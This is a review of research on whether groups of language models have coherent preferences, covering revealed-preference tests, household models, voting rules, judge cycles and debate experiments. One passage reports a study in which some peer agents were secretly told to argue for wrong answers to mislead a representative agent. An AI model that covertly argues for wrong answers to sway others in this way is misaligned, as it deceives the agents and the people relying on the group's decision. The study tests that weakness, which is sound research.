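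Two years later, larger models had nearly perfect scores. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on risky choices of 1.000 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 0.980 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.953 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Putting all 25 budgets in one prompt, or listing the possible answers, lowered the two small models' scores. The standard version kept each model's earlier answers in its context, which may have made its choices more consistent.

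The evidence on assigned roles conflicts. Wang, Yao and colleagues told the models to answer as people of different ages, sexes, education levels and occupations, and found no significant effect on the index. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Differences in the models, tasks or wording of the roles might explain the conflicting results. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, because it is unclear why choices made as an economist should be consistent with choices made as a biologist. A group often gives its members different roles, so their pooled choices could fail GARP even if each member is consistent in its own role.

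*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models in July 2026. Instead of giving them budgets, it made them choose between assets with stated returns and risks. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always rejected an asset with a lower return and higher risk than another. But adding such an asset to the list could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. All twelve were risk-averse, but the degree varied by developer. Models from several companies may therefore differ in risk aversion, which makes a group of them a better test case than a group of near-identical models.

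### How often two choosers pass as one

Passing GARP is weak evidence of a single chooser if several choosers with different tastes would also pass. A test's power is the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis. To check power, Chen and colleagues simulated respondents that divided each budget at random, and 99.9 per cent of them violated GARP. This makes random choice an unlikely explanation for GPT-3.5's scores, but it doesn't show how often the test would detect two choosers who are each consistent but have different tastes.

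Suppose one member of a group always spends 20 per cent of its budget on apples and the rest on pears, while another spends 80 per cent on apples. Each member's choices satisfy GARP on their own, because spending fixed shares maximises a standard utility function called Cobb-Douglas. If the pear lover answers the first question in the apple example and the apple lover answers the second, they make the two purchases in the table, and the pooled choices violate GARP.

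If the two members swap questions, their pooled choices pass the test. The apple lover buys eight apples and one pear in the first question, and the pear lover buys one apple and eight pears in the second. Each bundle would cost $17 at the other question's prices, so neither purchase reveals a preference for one bundle over the other. With equal budgets, the two members' choices can conflict only if the pear lover faces a higher price for pears and a lower price for apples than the apple lover does.

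Seror simulated pairs of agents with these tastes and took one purchase from each. Over 500,000 random draws of prices, the pooled purchases failed GARP less than 9 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw only two purchases would therefore usually find no sign that they came from two agents with clearly different tastes.

A few more choices from each agent make the test much more likely to detect a conflict. Five purchases from each of two agents allow 25 comparisons between them. If each comparison had an independent 8 per cent chance of revealing a conflict, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 per cent. In Seror's grocery data, the average probability that a pair of households passed fell from 0.99 with one month of purchases from each to 0.69 with five. It rose to 0.90 when Seror relaxed the requirement from exact compliance to an efficiency index of 0.95.

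That small allowance matters because two choosers can have a high index however many choices they make. If one member spends a share a of its budget on apples and the other spends 1 − a, and there are only two goods, the index of their pooled choices can never fall below

2√(a(1 − a))

This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The minimum is 0.80 when one member spends 20 per cent on apples and the other spends 80 per cent, 0.92 when they spend 30 and 70 per cent, and 0.98 when they spend 40 and 60 per cent. An index of 0.98, typical of people in these experiments, could therefore come from one slightly careless chooser or from two perfectly consistent ones with moderately different tastes.

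The relevant benchmark for a group comes from its own members' choices. A researcher could give the budgets to each member separately, use their choices to simulate a group in which members take turns choosing, and see how often the simulated group passes. If it passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass by the real group is very weak evidence that the real group has one set of preferences.

Some groups can pass even a powerful test. If the apple lover and the pear lover average their allocations, the group spends half its budget on each good whatever the prices. These choices satisfy GARP for any number of budgets, although neither member would spend the money that way. The test can distinguish averaging from taking turns, but passing it doesn't show that the two members have become one agent.

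### Households with one or two choosers

The unitary model of a household assumes that its members together maximise one utility function. If so, the household's purchases should satisfy GARP and, for a given total income, should not depend on which partner earned the money.

The economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative, the collective model, in the 1980s. In this model, each partner has a utility function, and the household reaches an efficient decision, meaning that no affordable alternative would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Under standard assumptions, the household maximises

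w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₂

where w is the first partner's influence. If w is fixed, the sum is itself a single utility function and the household looks like one chooser. But w may change with prices or with each partner's income. In the apple example, the pear lover could have had more influence in the first question and the apple lover in the second, so the household would violate GARP although both partners were consistent.

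In 1998 Martin Browning and Chiappori derived a test from how purchases respond to small price changes. For a single chooser, the effect of the price of apples on purchases of pears must equal the effect of the price of pears on purchases of apples, after compensating for the change in purchasing power. A couple's purchases can depart from this symmetry only in a restricted pattern, because every departure comes from changes in the single weight w.

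In Canadian survey data, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They did not reject the collective model's weaker conditions for couples. The comparison with single people makes this fairly strong evidence, since a general tendency to buy carelessly should have affected both groups. However, the test assumes a particular mathematical form for household demand, and Hubner (2026) warns in *It's complicated* that an incorrect form could distort the results.

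Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen avoided that assumption by deriving conditions similar to GARP for the collective model. An example shows how these conditions can rule out two choosers. Suppose a couple answers three questions, each with $30 to spend on three goods. In each question, a different good costs $3 a unit and the other two cost $1, and the couple buys ten units of the $3 good. Each time, it could have bought the bundles it chose in the other two questions for a total of $20.

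If the couple is efficient and extra goods never make either partner worse off, each bundle must be the clear favourite of at least one partner. Otherwise, each partner would like one of the other two bundles at least as much, and the couple could have made both partners better off by buying both of those bundles, with $10 to spare. But two partners can have at most two clear favourites, and there are three bundles, so no efficient couple could have made these choices.

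The same reasoning limits what the test can show about larger groups. Any set of choices no larger than the group could have come from members taking turns, so five choices can never rule out five members. Choices that fail the unitary test but pass the collective one also don't prove that there are two choosers, because the collective test's looser conditions allow many of the mistakes that one careless person might make.

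Economists who study couples often assume that people have the same tastes whether they are single or in a relationship, and Hubner tests this assumption. Surveys usually record only a couple's joint purchases, so Hubner can't compare partners with single people directly. Instead, the test replaces the partners' preferences with those of a single man and a single woman, and checks whether the couple's purchases still satisfy the collective conditions. If tastes are stable, the combinations that pass should be enough to account for the purchases of couples and single people across the population. The method allows that people with certain tastes may be more likely to find a partner.

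Hubner rejected the hypothesis that tastes are stable in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. The result doesn't show whether a couple is one chooser, since both partners' tastes could change and still differ from each other. But it suggests caution about predicting a group's choices from preferences its members revealed when choosing alone.

In *An Experiment on Risky Choice Amongst Households* (2005), Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro had established couples choose between gambles, both separately and jointly. The joint choices departed from expected utility theory in much the same ways as the individual ones. Deciding as a group therefore doesn't necessarily remove inconsistencies, particularly if the members share them.

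### Applying the tests to groups of models

The prices in these tests don't have to be amounts of money. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) applies Afriat's theorem to radar systems, treating a drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. The monograph also considers how to identify whether several radars are coordinating efficiently. A group of language models could divide limited computing time between tasks, with the time required for each task changing from one question to the next. This would be a real budget, whereas the points in most experiments are hypothetical.

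Many of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used can't be part of a budget. Nobody can buy a fraction of an asteroid strike, and a law that gives AIs property rights has no obvious price. Lives saved would work better, because an experimenter can vary how many lives a given sum would save in each of two countries.

Private consumption is also mostly absent from panels of models. In a household, one partner may eat the apples and the other the pears, and the collective model has to allow for every way they might have shared the fruit. A panel usually consumes nothing, and its decision is the same for every member. This removes the problem of hidden sharing but makes the assumption of efficiency harder to justify. Partners live with the results of their choices, so they have a reason to avoid plans that both dislike. An orchestrator may have no such reason and could choose an allocation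 that every worker would reject.

Language models have one major advantage over households as subjects, which is that a researcher can give each member the same budgets alone and then observe the group, rather than using single people's choices to stand in for those of partners. Training can also produce members that disagree. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained an open model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and the model's choices closely matched the targets.

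Suppose each member passes GARP alone, their pooled choices fail by a wide margin, and the group passes on the same budgets. The members can't have had the same preferences to begin with, and taking turns is very unlikely to explain the group's consistency. The group might still be averaging its members' allocations or following one member. Comparing its allocations with those the members chose alone would help distinguish the two, because only an average should change whichever member's allocation changes.

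## Experiments on groups that vote or follow an orchestrator

No research preprint up to late 2026 appears to fit a Thurstonian model, or a closely related one, to the joint choices of a group of language models. One possible exception is *Who Can We Trust?* by Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), which concerns juries of language models. *Can LLMs Rank?* by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) cites it among several papers that count cycles in comparisons of texts. Even if it fits such a model, a jury that judges which text is better isn't choosing between states of the world. Mazeika and colleagues recorded the votes of simulated citizens, but used them to train a single model.

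The number of answers needed would probably not prevent an experiment on a group. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a typical fit took about 9,100 answers from one model and covered 136 to 168 outcomes. Five members that vote independently would have to give about 45,500 answers in total. If they all answered the same pairs, the researcher could then work out the group's choices under majority voting or the random-member rule without asking more questions. The study counts an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option, which would have to change because it would hide a group's deadlocks.

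### Choice models for members and teams

The nearest published fit is to the members of a team. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had language models choose between plans for an emergency department from the perspective of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The agents saw only two facts about each of the 11 plans: the average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a unit for minor injuries. In every pair, the plan with the shorter wait needed longer opening hours. The probability of choosing that plan was

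P = σ(θw · Δw − θc · Δc + γz)

where σ is the logistic curve, Δw is the saving in waiting time and Δc is the increase in opening hours. The weights θw and θc measure how much the agent cares about each. The last term measures the pull of the first position, with z equal to 1 if the plan with the shorter wait comes first and −1 if it comes second. Suppose the first two terms add up to 0.3 and γ is 1. The agent then chooses the shorter wait 79 per cent of the time when it comes first and 33 per cent when it comes second.

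Position dominated the real choices. The researchers found evidence for only two of the six combinations of model and role that using the facts about the plans improved predictions on new pairs over a model that used only their order. A utility function fitted to a vote among such members would describe little, because the group would mostly pick whichever plan came first.

*Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) gives the team itself a utility for each option. This utility combines the rewards that the option offers the participants with estimates of how they negotiate. The probability that the team chooses option t is

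P(t) = e^(Ut) / Σ e^(Uo), summed over all the options o

which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The team's choice in that model is a hidden quantity that the researchers have to infer. Votes and orchestrators' rulings are visible, so a fit to a group of language models should be easier.

### The same ballots under different rules

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, reviewed 52 systems and found that most either let one agent decide or chose the answer with the most votes. To test other rules, they had ten copies of a model each rank the possible answers to a multiple-choice question, then counted the same ten rankings in several ways. For one further rule, the copies also scored the answers. In two other versions, an extra agent made the decision after reading either the copies' rankings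 or random ones.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU. The ranked pairs rule accepts the group's majority preferences from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

| Decision rule | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random member | 75.6 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 72.8 |
| Most first places | 82.5 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 72.9 |
| Borda count | 81.9 | 65.6 | 46.3 | 72.7 |
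| Ranked pairs | 81.9 | 65.6 | 46.0 | 72.9 |
| Highest total score | 80.7 | 63.0 | 37.7 | 71.3 |
| Orchestrator, real rankings | 82.1 | 64.7 | 36.5 | 73.0 |
| Orchestrator, random rankings | 70.9 | 36.9 | 32.2 | 46.3 |

Zhao and colleagues tested six rules that combine rankings, including three not shown here. For any given model and benchmark, the rules' accuracies differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. But accuracy doesn't measure how often the choice of rule changed the group's answer, because two rules can be right on different questions or give different wrong answers to the same question. Two rules with accuracies of 82.5 and 81.9 per cent could disagree on anywhere from 0.6 to 35.6 per cent of questions.

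These data can't be used to fit a utility function over a common set of outcomes, because each question has its own answers. The rankings could still show whether the majority's preferences among the answers to one question form a cycle. Comparing the six rules also reveals little about forced choices between two options, because all six then amount to a majority vote. For a pairwise experiment, it would be more useful to compare majority voting, a random member's choice, total scores and an orchestrator.

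Later work doesn't seem to have filled the gap. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) write that no one has yet systematically compared voting rules across domains and groups of stakeholders. They describe one study, by Uchoa and colleagues, that compared a single voting rule with mediation by a language model. The mediator could favour marginalised groups, while the voting rule tended to maximise overall utility.

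### Accuracy and consistency

One panel can be more accurate than another but less consistent. Suppose three essays, ranked from best to worst, are A, B and C. One panel prefers C to B, B to A and C to A. All three verdicts are wrong, but they fit a single ranking. Another panel prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Two of its three verdicts are right, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking fits them all.

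Perfect accuracy would guarantee consistency here because the right answers form an ordering. On a multiple-choice test, a question about chemistry and a question about law have no options in common, so even perfect accuracy would not guarantee consistency. Accuracy also doesn't show what a group would choose when no answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a benchmark that measures how well a group's decision represents its members' preferences.

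*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models have very high collective rationality. It measures this by how efficiently agents cooperate in games and how accurately groups answer questions. A high score therefore doesn't show that a group has coherent preferences or could rank outcomes without cycles.

### Cycles in judges' verdicts

Language models that judge other models' work often compare two answers at a time, which makes it possible to count cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo gave some intransitive verdicts, generally more when the compared systems performed similarly. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), cycles appeared in 64 per cent of GPT-4o's sets of comparisons on a programming benchmark and 38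 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. A set counts if it contains even one cycle, so these percentages are not the share of triples that are cyclic.

The same paper proposes pooling the verdicts of several judges and then removing inconsistent comparisons until no cycles remain. This procedure always produces an ordering, however inconsistent the judges were. The panel's own consistency should therefore be measured by the cycle rate after pooling but before removal, which no one seems to have published for a panel.

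The data to calculate one may already exist. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) has each of four judges compare every pair of outputs three times, using the same documents. Taking the majority of the 12 verdicts on each pair, and setting ties aside, would show whether the panel produces more or fewer cycles than its members.

Pokharel and colleagues, who tested three models one at a time, show why cycles alone are not enough. The models decided which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. The researchers measured consistency within a run by

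ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

where T is the number of cyclic triples and Tmax is the largest number possible for that many cases. If a respondent tosses a coin for each pair among 99 cases, ζ averages 0.03. They also compared the rankings from separate runs. Llama had the highest ζ on all four data sets, while Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run on all four, although its ζ was the lowest on three of them.

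The two measures would distinguish two kinds of group. If three members have the rankings in Condorcet's paradox, majority voting gives the same cycle in every run, so ζ is always 0 for those three outcomes. If one randomly drawn member answers all the questions in a run, ζ is always 1, but the ranking depends on which member is drawn. A researcher who ran the experiment only once could mistake the second group for a single chooser with a fixed ranking.

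Adding judges doesn't necessarily change a jury's accuracy much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made of copies of Qwen3-1.7B. One copy was right 46.3 per cent of the time, three were right 47.5 per cent and five were right 48.2 per cent. Each copy was wrong more often than right, so if their errors had been independent and every item equally hard for them, the accuracy of five would have fallen to about 43 per cent. The copies probably shared most of their errors, as repeated samples did in Li and Hai's data. Even when Kohli's nine different judges all agreed, which they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

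### Orchestrators that read their peers' arguments

The last two rows of the table for Zhao and colleagues show that workers influence the orchestrator. When the rankings were random, GPT-3.5's accuracy as an orchestrator fell from 64.7 to 36.9 per cent, while GPT-4's fell only from 82.1 to 70.9. The workers' influence in the same arrangement can therefore vary with the model used as orchestrator.

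*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examined this influence in more detail. A representative agent read the answers and reasons of five peers, in random order, and then gave the final answer. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions tested social bias, academic knowledge and the choice of software tools. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and smaller open models, all now old.

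Most representatives stayed fairly accurate with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time. Each additional misleading peer replaced an honest one, so the result combines the effects of more bad advice and less good advice.

Other comparisons kept the number of misleading peers the same and changed what they were like:

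- **Strength.** A representative based on Qwen2.5 7B did worse when the misleading peers used the larger Qwen2.5 14B.
- **Length.** When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the 7B model's accuracy on the bias questions fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The 14B model lost about 10 points on questions that contained enough information to answer them, but changed little on ambiguous ones.
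- **Style.** Appeals to credibility, logic or emotion cost the 14B model up to 7 points on ambiguous bias questions. They did no additional damage to the 7B model.

The collapse at three misleading peers is roughly what one would expect if the orchestrator counts votes. If an orchestrator also counts votes when workers report preferences, three workers with Condorcet's rankings could make its choices cyclic even though its own ranking is transitive. A utility function fitted to the orchestrator alone would then predict the group's choices badly. The effect of length makes fitting harder for a different reason, because the group might choose x or y depending on which worker wrote more.

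Ko and colleagues measured only accuracy, on questions with separate sets of answers, so their data can't show whether either problem occurs with preferences. An orchestrator that follows the majority makes a mistake when the majority is wrong about a fact, but following the majority may be the right choice when workers disagree about what is desirable.

### Orchestrators that combine people's ratings

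In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) studied how a single model settles a conflict between two people. Each request listed both users' ratings of five options. In one case, the first user gave option C a 1 and option D a 4, while the second gave C a 9 and D a 4. C had the higher total, 10 against 8, but D had the higher minimum, 4 against 1. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

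Du used 600 conflicts of this kind with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each model chose the option with the higher total, excluding requests on which it made no choice. In almost all other cases it chose the option with the higher minimum. The last column comes from a separate test of 250 conflicts and shows how often the choice changed when Du repeated an identical request.

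| Model | Invented ratings, no instruction | Invented ratings, model decides | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model decides | Changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 | 10.0 |

All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so these differences don't come from an inability to apply the rules. When the users said they wanted to decide how to combine the ratings, the models made a choice in only one of 3,600 responses and otherwise asked for guidance, which a forced-choice experiment would not allow.

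Unlike the accuracy studies, this one could support a limited utility fit, because the same combinations of ratings can recur across requests. For ratings r1 and r2, a researcher could estimate

U(r1, r2) = a(r1 + r2) + b · min(r1, r2)

and use the formula for choices among several options to predict which one the model picks. In the example, C has the higher utility if 2a is greater than 3b. The estimates would describe how one model weighs two people's interests, and they would probably differ between the columns of the table. To study an orchestrated group, the researcher would have to replace the users' ratings with ratings from worker agents.

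Comparing totals of fixed ratings can't produce a cycle, and neither can comparing minimums, but a sensible mixture of the two can. Suppose an orchestrator chooses the higher total unless the minimums differ by at least three points, in which case it protects the worse-off user:

| Option | First user | Second user | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
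| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

It chooses X over Y and Y over Z because of their totals, but Z over X because X leaves the second user with a 1. Du's requests offered five options at once, so we can't tell from them whether any of the models behaves this way, but we could tell by offering the same options two at a time.

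## Experiments on groups that debate or interact repeatedly

When the members of a group read one another's answers, the group may make a choice that no method of tallying their independent answers would produce. Researchers have good evidence that interaction can change which outcome a group prefers, but much less evidence about whether it changes how consistent the group's preferences are.

### Moral dilemmas in pairs and triads

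In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes language models more willing to accept harming some people to benefit a larger number. They used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and three Qwen models. Working alone, each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and then reflected on it privately.

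The groups were more accepting than models alone. In the fitted model, being in a group adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that a rating exceeds any given level. That amount was 0.31 over all the dilemmas and 0.59 for personal dilemmas, in which the agent harms the victim directly. Impersonal dilemmas, such as those that involve flipping a switch, showed no significant change. If a model alone rates an act above 4 half the time, a shift of 0.31 would raise that to 58 per cent, and a shift of 0.59 to 64 per cent. Among individual models, the effect ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in triads, to 1.65 for Gemma 3, which would raise 50 per cent to 84 per cent.

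Averaging the ratings of independent copies can't explain the shift, because the average would be the same as for one copy. Either the discussion changed the ratings or the extra rounds of thinking did.

The evidence for the proposed mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research suggesting that human groups become more utilitarian because they pay more attention to consequences. They suggest that models instead become less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between people, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when breaking it did the most good. Llama groups also became more accepting of some acts with the worst overall outcome, which is hard to call utilitarian.

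These accounts describe patterns in ratings, not processes inside the models, and the published results are inconsistent. According to the text, impartiality rose in groups, but in the table five of the six models score lower on it in groups than alone. If the table's signs are reversed, impartiality did rise, but the same reversal would mean that most models became less willing to use harm as a means. The direction of the overall shift is well supported, but the reason for it is unresolved.

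Discussion doesn't generally push models towards extremes. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for group polarisation, in which discussion moves opinions further in the direction the group already favoured. It found an average shift of −0.09 scale points across 24 configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

### Everyday dilemmas and the order of speaking

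The copies in those groups began with much the same views. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) paired different models, which often disagreed at the start. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose from five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault and that nobody was.

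In the simultaneous format, each model gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table shows the results for the two pairs that included GPT-4.1, as percentages of all 1,000 disputes.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | GPT-4.1 changed its verdict | Partner changed its verdict |
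|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | 0.6 | 41.2 |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict, so its first verdict was usually the pair's final one. With Gemini, it changed its verdict on only six disputes, so at least 820 of the pair's 826 agreed verdicts (99 per cent) matched GPT-4.1's verdict before discussion. With Claude, the figure was at least 97 per cent. A model of GPT-4.1 alone would therefore predict either pair's agreed verdicts almost perfectly, but this accuracy would reflect how rarely one member changed its verdict. In the pair without GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini each changed their verdicts on about a third of the disputes.

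Taking turns reversed the pattern. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, they did so only about 40 per cent of the time. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a logistic model to all the debates to separate two tendencies:

| Model | Odds of repeating its own last verdict multiplied by | Odds of giving a verdict it had just seen in the same round multiplied by |
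|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 seems to have stuck to whichever verdict came first, whether its own or another model's. Its stubbornness and conformity therefore depended on the format of the debate and were not fixed traits.

A researcher who fits a utility function to a debating group has to treat the speaking order as part of the decision rule. In three-way debates, more than 70 per cent of the verdicts cleared the writer when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but the effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The instructions matter too. When the prompt asked the models to weigh agreement as well as correctness, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict five times as often in debates with Claude and eighteen times as often in those with Gemini. Each debate ran only once, so the data don't show how often a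 group would repeat its verdict, which is needed to estimate its choice probabilities.

### Naming games and the size of the group

Group size can change a preference even when the members, the instructions and the format stay the same. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents pick one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game ends when nearly all recent encounters are matches. Using an earlier version of the game, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that populations of models can develop a shared bias that no single agent has.

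An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters can have only 1,365 memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to pick each word in every state, then simulated populations from those probabilities. This let them study thousands of agents without querying a model at each step, and the simulations closely matched runs that did query the model. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words. Each population consisted of copies of one model.

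The groups' preferences differed from the members' in three ways:

- **Amplified.** Llama groups strengthened the preference that single agents had between "American" and "Mexican".
- **Created.** GPT-4o agents started out neutral between "White" and "African", but groups tended to settle on "African".
- **Reversed.** A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

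Counting independent votes can produce only the first of these. If each voter is equally likely to choose either word, the majority is also equally likely to choose either word, regardless of the number of voters. The other two require agents whose choices depend on what they have already seen.

A simplified example shows how interaction can reverse agents' initial preference. Suppose an agent with no history picks x 60 per cent of the time. After meeting a partner who chose y, it always picks y, but after meeting one who chose x, it picks x only 70 per cent of the time. In a large population, the share choosing x falls from 60 per cent to 42, then 29, then 21, and eventually everyone chooses y, because agents respond more strongly to a partner who chose y than to one who chose x.

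A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group before this drift has much effect, but the luck averages out in a large one. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with a hundred and, after rounding, 100 per cent with a thousand. Above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about ten thousand for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". For two pairs of words, large Llama groups often failed to agree because the drift led them away from full agreement on either word.

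So a group can hold a perfectly steady preference that none of its members had. A utility function fitted to three Llama agents could also rank two outcomes in the opposite order from one fitted to thirty. But the group's preference is steady because the agents conform. They score points only by matching each other, and every matching word earns the same score. The group's preference for "African" resembles a country's convention of driving on the left. Even if the group chooses steadily within each pair of words, its preferences could still be incoherent, because its choices across several pairs could form a cycle.

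### How many voters remain after a debate

Unlike agents in a naming game, who have a reason to conform, agents in a debate are usually asked for the best answer, but they often end up agreeing anyway. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a model the same questions and had them exchange answers and reasons for up to twelve rounds. In a control condition called reflection, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers or reasons. The researchers tested three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

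On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 94 to 99 per cent of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36 per cent after reflection. Batra and colleagues converted the correlation between the copies' correctness into an effective number of voters, using the formula that Kohli applied to judges. Three debating copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three reflecting copies to 1.70 to 2.10.

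The number near one follows almost directly from the unanimity, because members who give the same answer are right or wrong together. It would be just as low if good arguments had persuaded everyone. It also covers only questions with a marked answer, although the benchmark includes moral and political questions without one. Other results bear more directly on whether the copies were persuaded:

- When groups that had split two to one became unanimous, they adopted the majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time.
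- Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers, while unanimous errors became 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than after reflection.
- When a copy changed its answer after reading its peers, its new answer was often already fixed before it wrote any reasoning of its own. For one model, this was true of 65 per cent of changes after debate and 22 per cent after reflection.
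- The peers' reasons still mattered. On questions about values, they accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of a message's influence, and the bare answers for the rest.

The copies seem to have responded to their peers' arguments without weighing them well. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) likewise found that majority pressure made agents less likely to correct mistakes on their own in logic puzzles. Models also seem to conform more than people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of models with groups of people discussing the same kind of problem, and found that the models' changes of answer followed their peers' positions more closely.

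### Agreement without peers

Some of the agreement after a debate has other causes. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. In the cases that Shu could follow throughout, unanimity rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent in one round of debate, and 96 per cent of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the model had seen. To find the cause, Shu repeated the round on 280 cases and varied what each model saw before it answered again.

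| What each model saw | Unanimous cases (%) |
|---|---|
| First answers, before any second round | 43.2 |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2 |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9 |

A second look alone produced about 80 per cent of the increase, and the peers' reasons added only 4.3 percentage points. The request to look again mostly determined whether a model changed its verdict, but its peers influenced the direction, even when their verdicts were random. With random verdicts, about 90 per cent of changes went towards the majority shown.

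Private reconsideration produced much less agreement in the experiment by Batra and colleagues, where about 64 per cent of contested groups still disagreed after twelve rounds. The tasks may explain the difference. Code is either correct or not, so a more careful look should lead different models to the same verdict, whereas the benchmark Batra and colleagues used included moral dilemmas and policy questions. Their result is probably the better guide to how preferences behave. For either kind of task, a study of discussion needs a control group that reconsiders in private. Keshmirian and colleagues compared lone ratings with ratings after six rounds of discussion, so some of the utilitarian shift they found may come from the extra thinking.

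Shu also found that disagreement can disappear from the data when cases are dropped. Of the 600 original cases, 277 dropped out in the first round of debate because at least one model gave an unreadable answer. Votes had initially split four to three on 31 per cent of the dropped cases, but on only 4 per cent of those that remained. A utility function fitted to the remaining cases would have seemed to describe the group's choices better than it did.

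### When members keep their positions

Recent models don't always conform. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. Members' final answers matched their initial ones in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons. However, 71 to 96 per cent of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker under friendly instructions, compared with 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. A transcript full of agreement is therefore poor evidence that anyone changed position. The stable answers don't show that members would have resisted a united majority, because those who already held the same view had little reason to move.

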